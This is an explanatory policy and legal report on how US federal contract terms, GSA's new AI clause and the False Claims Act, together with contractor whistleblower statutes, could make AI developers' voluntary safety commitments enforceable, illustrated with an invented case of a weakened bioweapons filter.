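# Government contract terms and the False Claims Act as ways to enforce AI safety commitments

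## Voluntary safety commitments and how the government buys AI

Government contract terms and the False Claims Act (FCA) could make some of an AI developer's safety promises enforceable in the United States. A contract term can turn a voluntary promise into a legal obligation for a company that sells to the government. The FCA makes anyone who knowingly submits false claims for federal money liable for triple damages and penalties. It also allows a private person, called a relator, to sue on the government's behalf in a qui tam suit. The relator, who is often an employee of the company, receives a share of whatever the government recovers. Relators have used the act against defense and healthcare companies for decades, but courts have yet to settle how it applies to AI.

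The idea attracts interest mainly because the alternatives are weak. Most of AI developers' safety promises are voluntary, and an employee who reports a broken promise may have no law to rely on.

### What developers promise

A voluntary safety commitment is a promise about testing, safeguards or security that a developer makes publicly or to other developers, and that no law or contract requires it to keep. Large developers usually collect these promises in a document called a safety framework. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes it as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Some parts are deliberately less firm. The goals in the company's safety roadmap, for instance, are targets against which Anthropic will grade itself in public rather than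 "hard commitments."

Other parts are firmer. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose and the precautions it takes, every three to six months. Anyone can check whether the reports appear on schedule. Anthropic also promises that its practices will match the latest Risk Report, or that it will disclose the differences. Only an insider could check this second promise, so whistleblowers would be needed to reveal a breach.

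Under the policy, staff who find a breach can report it, anonymously if they wish, and Anthropic promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. But the promise not to retaliate is in the same voluntary document as the promise the company broke. Anthropic can also rewrite the document with its board's approval, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. The February version dropped an earlier commitment to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may well be right, but a company could not use that argument to release itself from a contract.

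Developers' joint promises are no firmer. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on frontier AI with President Trump at the White House. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create a board committee to read the results, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding." No one announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That month, Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

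Some AI safety practices are now required by law. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices line up with the legal requirements in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Its older Preparedness Framework also contains practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise handles its legal duties in documents separate from its scaling policy. A company can therefore have two similar safety practices, one that the law requires and one that it has only promised, and an employee who sees a breach needs to know which kind it is.

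### Why reporting a broken promise is risky

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for reporting wrongdoing. The United States has no general whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and each statute for private workers protects only reports about particular kinds of wrongdoing, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Most state laws protect only reports that someone broke the law, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch name New York as the exception.

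This scheme handles broken voluntary commitments poorly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives the example of a developer that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. The release may be dangerous, yet it may not violate any existing law. An engineer who reports it to a federal agency and then loses their job would need a statute that covers the report, and there may not be one.

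California's SB 53 narrows the gap somewhat. It protects reports of danger from a developer's activities, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that the danger must be catastrophic, meaning it could kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion worth of harm. The act also protects reports that a developer violated the act itself, which is useful because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify for protection.

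In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. It would protect employees of AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, even if no one had broken a law. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

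Without a statute to protect them, employees depend on publicity. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, which other employees may not get.

Bommasani and colleagues note that public-sector whistleblower protections may sometimes reach private employees when the government buys AI from their employer. Two statutes provide most of this protection. Section 4712 (41 U.S.C. 4712) forbids reprisals against employees of federal contractors and grantees for certain disclosures, including those about violations of law related to a federal contract. Section 4701 (10 U.S.C. 4701) is the corresponding law for contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. These statutes are useful to AI employees because a safety promise that becomes part of a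 federal contract is no longer only company policy.

### How developers deal with the government

Whether any of this helps depends on the kind of agreement a developer has. The six common kinds differ in who pays whom and in the rules that come with the money.

| Agreement | Who pays whom | Rules that attach |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | An agency pays the developer for goods or services. | The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rulebook for federal buying, and the agency's own supplement to it. |
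| Sale through a reseller or cloud provider | An agency pays the reseller, which pays the developer. | The FAR governs the reseller's contract. The developer's duties come from its deal with the reseller and from any license terms the agency accepts. |
| Subcontract | An agency pays a prime contractor, which pays the developer. | The FAR governs the prime contract. The developer takes on the clauses that the prime contractor passes down. |
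| Other transaction (OT) | An agency pays the developer, often for research or a prototype. | Chiefly the terms the two sides negotiate. The FAR generally does not apply. |
| Grant | An agency pays the recipient to carry out work with a public purpose. | Federal grant rules and the conditions of the award, not the FAR. |
| Unpaid research or testing agreement | Usually no one pays; each side contributes staff, access or equipment. | The agreement itself and the statute that authorizes it. |

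*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, examines 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Many agencies order from the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalog for which the General Services Administration (GSA) has already agreed prices and terms with vendors, rather than negotiate a contract from scratch. In August 2025 GSA also reported government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because GSA's terms apply across many agencies, its new clause for language models, in effect since October 19, 2026, is especially important for enforcing AI safety commitments.

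Ordering from an existing contract is quick, but the buyer has to accept its terms. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they used one to meet a deadline for a tool that helps communities plan for disasters. Under its terms, they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Agencies sometimes receive AI under contracts that have no AI terms, and therefore no terms that could include a safety commitment. For example, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that no one had requested.

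When a developer sells AI through a reseller or as a subcontractor, it may never send the government an invoice. The developer can still be liable under the FCA if it causes someone else to submit a false claim. But two agreements then matter, and a safety duty in the government's contract with the reseller or prime contractor may be missing from that company's contract with the developer.

Other transactions (OTs) are important mostly because the military uses them. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded OTs with ceilings of $200 million each to four leading AI companies. Congress created this type of agreement partly to attract firms that dislike federal procurement's special accounting systems and intellectual property demands. But GAO has warned that OTs carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than contracts under the FAR. The parties to an OT are free to write a stricter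 safety duty than any standard clause contains, or to leave safety out.

The FCA is hardest to apply to unpaid agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's standards institute, tests AI models under agreements with developers. The government may learn most about a model's dangers from this kind of testing, but if no federal money changes hands, there is ordinarily no claim for payment that could be false.

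### How much money is involved

The best recent count, in Denford, Dawson and Desouza's *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), covers 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention artificial intelligence. Agencies had obligated, or legally committed, $7.2 billion under these contracts, and would spend $91.8 billion if they used them in full. For the previous batch, from January 2022 to September 2023, the figures were $675 million and $4.6 billion.

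The smaller number is the better guide here, since no one can submit a false claim for work that an agency never orders. Spread evenly over the period, $7.2 billion comes to just under $3 billion a year. Agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026), so AI accounts for less than half of one percent of that total. The AI figure is rough because it misses AI that a contract's description does not mention. It also covers every sort of AI, from image recognition to chatbots, so it doesn't measure what the leading model developers earn from the government.

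The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of the contracts' potential value, or $90.7 billion. The Department of Health and Human Services has the second-largest number of contracts, but their potential value is $138 million. A legal tool that worked only for civilian purchases would therefore miss nearly all of the potential spending. Denford and colleagues also find that large established vendors now dominate. In their previous study, these included Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir and Accenture Federal Services. Because these firms build systems for agencies and may put another company's model inside, the subcontract row of the table is more important than it looks.

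### The chain from promise to lawsuit

For a broken safety commitment to end in a successful FCA suit by an employee who is safe from reprisal, five things have to be true:

1. A duty binds the developer.
2. The developer breaches it.
3. An employee may safely report the breach.
4. A claim for federal money was false because of the breach.
5. A suit can go forward.

Not every safety term in a federal agreement binds the developer. Some terms do, such as a duty to tell the agency when the developer weakens a safeguard, but a use restriction binds the government by limiting what it may do with the model. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let its tools be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the defense secretary responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk, as Denford and colleagues recount. Those limits were the best-known AI safety terms of the year, but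 they applied to the customer. If the Pentagon had accepted them and then ignored them, Anthropic would not have broken any duty, and the Pentagon's violation would not have made the company's invoices false.

Suppose a contract requires a developer to notify the agency within ten days of weakening a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The developer loosens the filter to reduce false alarms, tells no one, and keeps sending its monthly invoice. An engineer notices and informs the agency's inspector general. The first two links hold, and the third depends on the contractor whistleblower statutes. The fourth, which is the least certain, depends on whether the developer's silence made the invoices false under the FCA. In *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, Fina and Suzor expect most FCA cases against AI contractors to concern false statements about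 what a model can do, such as inflated accuracy or hidden bias. They also expect liability for false certifications of cybersecurity and risk management, which is closer to the filter example.

The answer depends on the agreement. If the developer had made the same promise only on its website, the argument would probably fail at its first step. An unpaid testing agreement could involve the same duty and the same breach, but there would be no invoice. If the agency had bought the model through a reseller, the notification duty might bind the reseller, which knew nothing about the filter.

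Some of the links do not depend on the others. The contractor statutes do not require a false invoice, so the engineer could be protected even if an FCA suit would fail. A relator can also win an FCA suit without having suffered a reprisal. A safety term may therefore be worth having even where the fourth link fails, because it can still make it safer for someone inside the company to tell the government what happened.

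## How a safety promise becomes a contract term

A safety promise can enter an agreement with the government in several ways, and they differ in how easily the developer can later argue that it promised nothing.

### Routes into a contract

A safety promise most often becomes a contract term through a standard clause, which is text that procurement regulations prescribe for every contract of a certain kind. The contracting officer, the official with authority to sign and change an agency's contracts, has to insert the clause, and the vendor usually has to accept it or give up the contract. A standard clause may bind a company even if the contract omits it. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims read a missing clause into a contract because the regulations required it. Later courts have done the same for other mandatory clauses that express an important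 procurement policy.

The two sides can also negotiate their own term, which may be stricter or looser than the standard one. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of GSA's AI clause, allowed an agency and a vendor to revise several paragraphs when they placed an order, including the one that required notice of weakened safeguards. A cautious agency could have asked for more notice, but one in a hurry could have given up the notice requirement, which was the most useful safety term in the document.

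A contract can also incorporate another document by reference, which makes that document binding without reprinting it. Federal contracts do this routinely. AT&T's *EIS Section I Contract Clauses*, part of a telecommunications contract with GSA, has a table of about nine pages listing FAR clauses that apply even though the contract does not print their text. An agency could incorporate a developer's safety framework the same way with a single sentence.

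A contract clause that incorporates a company's safety policy would have to be worded precisely. In *Northrop Grumman Information Technology v. United States* (2008), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit required language clear enough to leave no doubt about which document the parties meant, or that they meant to incorporate it. The agency would also need to specify one version of the policy by its date. Anthropic revises its scaling policy often, so a contract that incorporated the policy "as amended" would let Anthropic rewrite its own obligations.

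Other promises start as representations, which are statements of fact that a vendor makes to win the work. A developer might write in its proposal that, before releasing any model, it tests whether the model could help someone build biological weapons. If the contract makes the proposal part of the agreement, the developer has to keep running those tests. Otherwise, the statement only describes what the developer did when it bid, although a lie at that stage can still be fraud.

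A signed certification leaves the least room for argument about what a company told the government, because someone at the company states in writing that a specific thing is true. GSA's March draft would have made vendors certify, at the end of a contract, that they had deleted the government's data. The final clause asks for written documentation of the deletion instead, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a guide to the clause for private buyers. This change matters because a false certification is about the easiest kind of false statement to prove.

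A safety framework on a company's website is none of these things. The company addresses it to the public, no contracting officer has agreed to it, and no payment depends on it. It does not become a contract term even if an official read it and chose the vendor partly because of it. The vendor's terms of service usually don't make it one either. They often link to a usage policy, but that policy consists mostly of use restrictions, which bind the agency rather than the developer.

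### How GSA arrived at its clause

GSA has the fullest current example of a standard AI clause, though the clause did not begin as a measure against catastrophic risk. In January 2026, the agency announced that it would add AI terms to the Federal Supply Schedule, also called the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS). GSA's *Significant Changes Attachment for MAS Refresh 31* listed two executive orders and several White House memos as the basis for the change. One of the orders, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles."

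The March draft reflected that history. It required vendors to use only American AI systems and to make commercial efforts to keep their systems truthful and free of "ideological dogmas." Vendors also had to license their systems for any lawful government purpose, and the systems could not refuse a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. The draft required vendors to report weakened guardrails, but the law firm Gibson Dunn pointed out in *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) that these licensing and refusal terms would restrict filters and other guardrails that the law does not require.

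Vendors objected to the clause, and GSA postponed it. GSA took comments until April 3. In May, *Here's What Contractors Need to Know About GSA Multiple Award Schedule (MAS)* (Hagan, 2026) reported that the next Schedule update would not include the clause.

On June 17 GSA published a heavily revised draft and asked for comments again. The title now referred to safeguarding "data within" language models rather than safeguarding AI systems. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March version applied whenever a contractor provided or used AI under a GSA contract, while the June version applied only when a language model processed government data. However, the June draft was no longer tied to the Schedule and could apply to GSA's other contracts. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*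 (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, noted new protections for vendors, including written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could terminate a contract for cause.

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir wanted it to withdraw the rule. BSA, a software trade group, asked it to judge models by widely available methods rather than by government standards that vendors could not see. Several comments concerned the notice duty that matters most for AI safety. BSA wanted GSA to revise the duty, and *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) called for less absolute wording on what counts as a material change.

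GSA issued the final clause on September 28 as a class deviation, a change an agency makes to its procurement rules for a whole category of contracts without formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on October 19 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts but don't have to, so the agreements GSA reached with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2025 would contain it only if they have been amended.

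GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. Until then, it can withdraw the deviation about as easily as it made it, though the clause would remain in contracts that already contain it. If a contracting officer left the clause out by mistake, a court might be less willing to read it into the contract than a clause that had gone through full rulemaking.

GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule through Refresh 34, an update to the Schedule's terms set for November 6, 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A refresh changes the terms offered to new vendors. For vendors that already have a Schedule contract, GSA uses a mass modification, which each vendor has to accept. GSA's *Administrative Notice for MAS Refresh 19 and Upcoming Mass Modification* (2023) gave vendors 90 days to accept, and a vendor that missed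 the deadline could lose its contract. With the same deadline, a modification sent on November 6 would give vendors until February 4, 2027. So in late 2026, anyone who wants to rely on the clause has to check whether the particular contract includes it.

### Which sales the clause covers

The clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agent or similar product in which the model is a material feature, and when government data goes into or comes out of the model. It also covers document and productivity tools with a built-in language model. The clause is "self-deleting", meaning it automatically drops out of the contract, if the contractor uses the model only in its internal systems or if the government neither requires nor uses the product's language model. The unrequested chatbot in GSA's building-maintenance software might therefore fall outside the clause until employees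 started to use it. Even then, the vendor could argue that the chatbot was not a material feature.

Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting company policies, terms of service and click-through agreements. A developer therefore can't escape the notice duty through its standard terms, for instance by reserving the right to change the model at any time without telling customers. The clause could also override a developer's use restrictions, but only those that conflict with it. The March draft's license for any lawful purpose, with its ban on refusals, was important for that reason. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed a narrower license in the June version, and Will's account of the final clause mentions no ban on refusals.

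The rules for subcontractors changed more than almost anything else. Under the June draft, duties would have passed down the whole supply chain to developers with no contract with the government, as the lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026). Bruce Andrews of Nvidia objected that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely agreed. The final clause passes down only to subcontractors that both handle government data and help design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model.

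This rule makes sense for protecting data, because a company that never sees government data has little to protect. But it leaves a gap in safety, because a model's developer is usually the company that can weaken its safeguards. Suppose an integrator, a firm that builds systems from other companies' products, runs a developer's model on its own servers, so the developer never sees a government prompt. The developer then ships an update with weaker safeguards. The developer may not count as a subcontractor, and the integrator has to report only changes it has identified. If the developer doesn't mention the weaker safeguards, the integrator may never find out.

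The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, but it only has to use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors. It can show compliance with attestations from the subcontractors and records of its own checks. If an attestation is false, it could become important in a lawsuit because the subcontractor made the statement in writing.

### Notice of weakened safeguards

The most valuable part of the clause for AI safety is a notice duty. A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that reduces the model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, increases bias in its outputs, or makes it less truthful or less capable. According to Zava, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any negative effects the contractor found.

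The contractor may weaken a safeguard without permission as long as it reports the change. The government can use the weaker model for a week before it is told. Because the deadline starts when the contractor identifies a change, a contractor that rarely tests its updates will identify few changes and have few to report. This gives contractors a reason to test less, which a term requiring tests after every update would remove.

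Still, this duty is much easier to enforce than a general promise to be careful. An employee can establish a breach from a few records: the date of the change, an internal evaluation that found weaker safeguards, and the absence of a notice. The main dispute would be over whether the change was material. The final clause reads "material change that materially increases", followed by a list that begins with output bias. A contractor could argue that both tests also apply to guardrails, so a small reduction in them doesn't count.

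The developer could also argue that the safeguard had improved. A filter against dangerous requests usually scores each request and blocks those above a threshold. If the developer raises the threshold, the filter blocks fewer innocent questions but misses more dangerous ones. The developer would call this a better filter. The argument is weak if the developer's own tests show that more dangerous requests get through, because the duty covers a reduction in guardrails even when the product becomes more useful.

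The March draft set a 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents. Under the final clause, as Wiley Rein describes it, a contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. Missing the seven-day deadline may itself be a material violation, in which case a company that stayed silent would breach the 72-hour duty as well. But Wiley Rein lists the 72-hour duty among several that concern supervising subcontractors, so a company might argue that it covers only subcontractors' violations.

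### Accuracy, testing and suspension

The final clause drops most of the "unbiased AI principles." Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal and said the changes showed how unworkable the old requirement was, both technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret the new wording broadly.

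The accuracy duty is a weak basis for a lawsuit. All language models make mistakes, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the contractor failed to make reasonable efforts. A relator would need evidence about those efforts, such as a decision to cancel accuracy tests to save money.

The government's right to run its own tests may do more for safety. The government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It can test the system as its employees use it, rather than a demonstration copy, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the necessary tools. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that no one can tell what "ideological content" means. But the same right would let an agency check every month whether a model had started to help with biological weapons, and the agency might then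 discover a weakened safeguard without a whistleblower.

The government may also suspend its use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Suspension is a strong threat because it can immediately interrupt a contractor's income, but agencies are not required to use it. A poor test result is not in itself a breach. If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25 percent of the order's value.

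### Safety duties, data duties and what is missing

The clause's main terms protect different things, and they vary in how strictly they bind the contractor.

| Term | What it mainly protects | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of weakened guardrails | AI safety | Firm, but the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change |
| Tools for the government's own tests | AI safety and accuracy | Best efforts |
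| Accurate, objective answers | Accuracy | Reasonable efforts |
| Access to a replacement model before the old one goes, for 30 days (major versions) or 15 (minor ones) | Continuity of service, with time for tests | Reasonable efforts |
| Summaries of the steps an AI agent took | Human oversight | Covers only steps that the system performs and records |
| Deletion of government data and custom models at the end of the contract | Data protection | Firm, unless the government directs otherwise in writing |
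| Limits on service providers' access to government data | Data protection | Firm: access only as far as the contract requires |

Most of the data duties are firm, but most of the duties closest to AI safety have a qualifier such as "reasonable efforts." The notice duty has no such qualifier, so it is the best candidate for enforcement. Some qualifiers are reasonable. For example, Zava notes that the clause describes the summary of an agent's steps as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning." No developer could honestly promise such an explanation today.

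The larger problem is that a developer could comply with the entire clause while breaking the most important promises in its safety framework. The March draft did not limit the training of dangerous models, require tests for dangerous capabilities before release, or require protection of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) against theft. Neither Wiley Rein nor Will mentions any such duty in the final version. The clause also does not apply to models that a company uses only internally, however capable they are.

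A safety framework might still reach the government through the clause's documentation duty, which requires contractors to supply certain documents about their models on request. In the March draft, these included system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and safeguards. A developer that handed over its safety framework in response would be describing its practices to a customer without promising to continue them. But if the description was false when the developer gave it, the contract file would now contain a false statement.

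### The duty to disclose fraud

Most large federal contracts also contain FAR 52.203-13, the Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct. Under this clause, a contractor must notify the agency's inspector general in writing, with a copy to the contracting officer, when it has credible evidence that one of its managers, employees, agents or subcontractors violated the FCA in connection with the contract. The same applies to federal crimes involving fraud, bribery, conflicts of interest or illegal gratuities. For an order under the Schedule, the contractor must notify the inspectors general of both the ordering agency and GSA.

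The clause applies to contracts that last at least 120 days and exceed a set value, which was $6 million from 2020 and is periodically adjusted for inflation. Sellers of commercial products and services are exempt from the clause's requirement to set up a formal compliance program, but they must still disclose. The duty to disclose lasts until three years after the final payment. If a company's senior managers knowingly ignore it, the government can debar the company, which means banning it from new federal contracts.

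The exact wording now depends on the contract, because the government is rewriting the whole FAR. In May 2025 the council in charge of the regulation issued guidance for agencies to adopt the new text by class deviation, before formal rulemaking. The Commerce Department's *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (Bradley, 2025) issued such a deviation for parts 1 through 53. The rewrite can't remove the disclosure duty entirely, because a statute (41 U.S.C. 3509) requires the FAR to make contractors report overpayments and violations of federal criminal law. But the statute doesn't mention the FCA. The duty to disclose FCA violations comes from the regulation alone, so a lawyer would want to check that the contract's version includes it.

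FAR 52.203-13 is of limited use for enforcing a safety term because an ordinary breach of contract does not trigger it. A developer that fails to report a weakened safeguard has to disclose this under the clause only if there is credible evidence of fraud or an FCA violation, and it is unsettled whether the breach makes its invoices false. Company lawyers who think the invoices were accurate will conclude that there is nothing to disclose. GSA's notice duty does not require evidence of fraud or an FCA violation, so it applies even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

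### An invented case

The remaining steps use an invented case. A civilian agency orders an AI assistant for its staff directly from the company that developed the model. The order falls under a Schedule contract that contains the final GSA clause and FAR 52.203-13. The order lasts one year and costs $12 million, and the developer invoices the agency for $1 million on the last day of each month. Each invoice lists the month, the service and the price, and contains no certification about safety. The developer also has a safety framework on its website, but the contract does not mention the framework.

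The assistant has a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. At the end of month three, just after sending that month's invoice, the developer raises the filter's threshold because users have complained that it blocks innocent questions about medicine. An engineer tests the filter before and after the change and finds that dangerous requests now get through noticeably more often. She sends the results to her manager and asks whether anyone has told the agency. The manager replies that the change is routine.

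The developer has identified the change by then, so its notice is due seven days into month four, but it sends none. The assistant otherwise works as well as before, and the agency, which runs no tests of its own, doesn't notice the change. By the end of the year, the agency has paid $3 million for the months before the change and $9 million for those after it.

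## Legal protection for contractor employees who report a breach

The engineer in the hypothetical case has told her manager that a weakened filter lets through more requests for help with biological weapons. If the company fires her for that, or for taking her test results to the agency, her main remedy is section 4712. Congress passed it in 2013 as a four-year pilot and made it permanent in 2016. It protects contractors' employees who make reports, whether or not the contract contains a safety term.

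According to Judge Clifton (2026) in *Krzesni v. Wellpinit School District*, an employee must prove that she belongs to the group the statute covers, that she disclosed the kind of information it protects to a person or body it lists, and that she suffered a reprisal for doing so.

### Who can report, and to whom

Section 4712, in the U.S. Code's *Title 41*, protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors, grantees and subgrantees. An inspector general and then a trial judge read it too narrowly when they decided that it did not cover Karen Fuerst, a lawyer fired by the Atlanta Housing Authority, which depends on federal grants. Judge Branch (2022), in *Karen Fuerst v. The Housing Authority of the City of Atlanta, Georgia*, held for the Eleventh Circuit that section 4712 covers employees of every federal grantee. Fuerst still lost because of what she had reported and when she had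 reported it.

Independent contractors have weaker legal protection than employees. A specialist whom a developer hires for two weeks to attack a model, for example, may not count as anyone's employee.

If the agency bought the model through a reseller, the engineer would have to argue that her company was a subcontractor, a term that section 4712 does not define. GSA's clause binds only some subcontractors, but the statute does not contain that limit. So an engineer might be protected even when the clause does not bind her employer.

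Sometimes the retaliation comes from a company above the employer in the contracting chain. Barry Angeline, who worked for a subcontractor, trained staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency. He reported mismanagement there, and a manager at the prime contractor then removed him from the project. In *Angeline v. ATCS, PLLC*, a federal trial court rejected his theory that one contractor's employee can sue any other contractor. It read the statute as covering only the employee's own employer or, at most, a company with similar power over the employee. The case continued because the prime contractor had not shown that it lacked such power. An integrator that has a developer's engineer removed from a project could also face the argument that it held such power.

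The statute lists seven permitted recipients.

| Permitted recipient | Example in the invented case |
|---|---|
| A member of Congress or a representative of a committee | Staff of a committee that oversees the agency |
| An inspector general | The inspector general of the ordering agency or of GSA |
| The Government Accountability Office | An investigator there |
| A federal employee who oversees or manages the contract | The contracting officer |
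| An authorized official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency | A federal prosecutor |
| A court or grand jury | The court where she sues or testifies |
| A manager or other employee of the company whose job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct | A compliance officer, and possibly her own manager |

Section 4712 does not protect an employee for reporting a breach to journalists, the public, outside safety researchers, rival developers, or agency employees who merely use the assistant. The exclusion of rival developers could matter in AI, because if two companies relied on the same flawed safeguard, an engineer at one would not be protected for warning the other.

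The law for government employees is broader because it doesn't limit protection to disclosures made to a fixed list of recipients. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, could therefore claim protection for an interview with the *Washington Post*. The law does exclude disclosures that a law or certain executive orders prohibit, as Federal Legal Corner's *MSPB Upholds Former Park Police Chief's Removal* explains.

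### What the report has to contain

The employee must reasonably believe that her information is evidence of one of five kinds of wrongdoing:

- a violation of law, rule or regulation, if it is related to a federal contract or grant
- a danger to public health or safety that is "substantial and specific"
- gross mismanagement of such a contract or grant
- gross waste of federal money
- abuse of authority in connection with a federal contract or grant

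An employee's belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. The test is whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion. Branch added that colleagues' support or disagreement doesn't determine whether a belief is reasonable, since those who disagree may be protecting their own jobs.

Fuerst's case shows how strict the test can be. Her new chief executive wanted to force a building company to accept worse terms. Fuerst warned that the dispute could make the housing authority miss a financing deadline in its federal grant, and the authority fired her before the deadline. Branch wrote that Section 4712 does not let an employee "blow the whistle before the foul." The court found Fuerst's belief unreasonable because the plan was not final and the building company might have agreed to the terms.

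This rule suits AI safety poorly because the most useful warnings come before any harm. Reporting deadlines help somewhat. GSA's clause gives the developer seven days to report a weakened safeguard, so if it hasn't done so by the eighth day, employees have a breach to report, even if nobody has misused the model.

Branch also defined gross mismanagement as an error so serious that reasonable people could not debate whether it was an error. The decision to raise a filter's threshold probably does not meet that definition, since blocking fewer innocent questions is a legitimate aim. Hiding the test results from the customer comes closer to meeting it.

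A report can also go unprotected if it is worded too mildly. David Krzesni ran a federal grant for a school district in Washington State, which spent $55,011 of it on a trip to Hawaii without federal approval. He described the trip in an annual report to the government, but the report presented it as serving the grant's goals. He also said that he had asked a supervisor, "So this is how we do things?" Clifton held that neither the report nor the question was a protected disclosure, because neither contained information that pointed to misconduct.

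Engineers often report problems in neutral language. For example, an engineer might write in a ticket that a filter now catches 88 percent of test prompts instead of 95. Under the reasoning in *Krzesni*, that might not qualify for legal protection. She should add that the contract required notice of the change and that she believes the company has not given it.

### Is a breach of contract a violation of law?

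None of the five categories covers an ordinary breach of contract. A developer that negotiates a duty to test its model every month but tests it every six weeks has breached its contract, but it is hard to name a law, rule or regulation that it has violated.

The employee has a better argument when the contract term comes from a regulation. The standard clauses of the FAR are part of a federal regulation, so a contractor that breaks one has acted against the regulation's wording. The contractor would reply that the regulation only tells contracting officers to insert the clause, and that the contractor's duty comes from signing the contract.

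GSA's AI clause is harder to fit within the statute because GSA issued it as a class deviation, without formal rulemaking. The engineer's best argument is that the deviation is a "rule." Congress listed rules separately from laws and regulations, and courts try to give every word in a statute a meaning. The Eleventh Circuit applied that principle in Fuerst's favor when it decided that "grantee" had to mean something. An agency-wide instruction that contracting officers must follow is naturally called a rule, even if it is not a regulation. This seems the better reading, but a court could still decide that the rule binds only GSA's own staff.

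The closest appellate decision concerns section 4701, the defense version of the law. A drunken co-worker shoved Sana Kappouta, a linguist for a defense contractor, at the bar of the US embassy compound in Baghdad. Her employer fired her after she reported the shove and resisted a transfer. Kappouta argued that the assault was a violation of law related to the contract, citing clauses on ethics and criminal conduct that regulations required in the contract. The Ninth Circuit ruled against her in *Kappouta v. Valiant Integrated Services, LLC* (2023). It held that a violation is related to a contract if it has to do with the contract's purpose or affects the services that the contractor provides, and it found the clauses she cited too vague or too remote from the assault.

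The court did not decide whether breaking a required clause itself violates a regulation. But the engineer would easily meet the court's test for a connection to the contract, because the filter is part of the service the agency buys and the notice duty specifically covers changes like the one she found.

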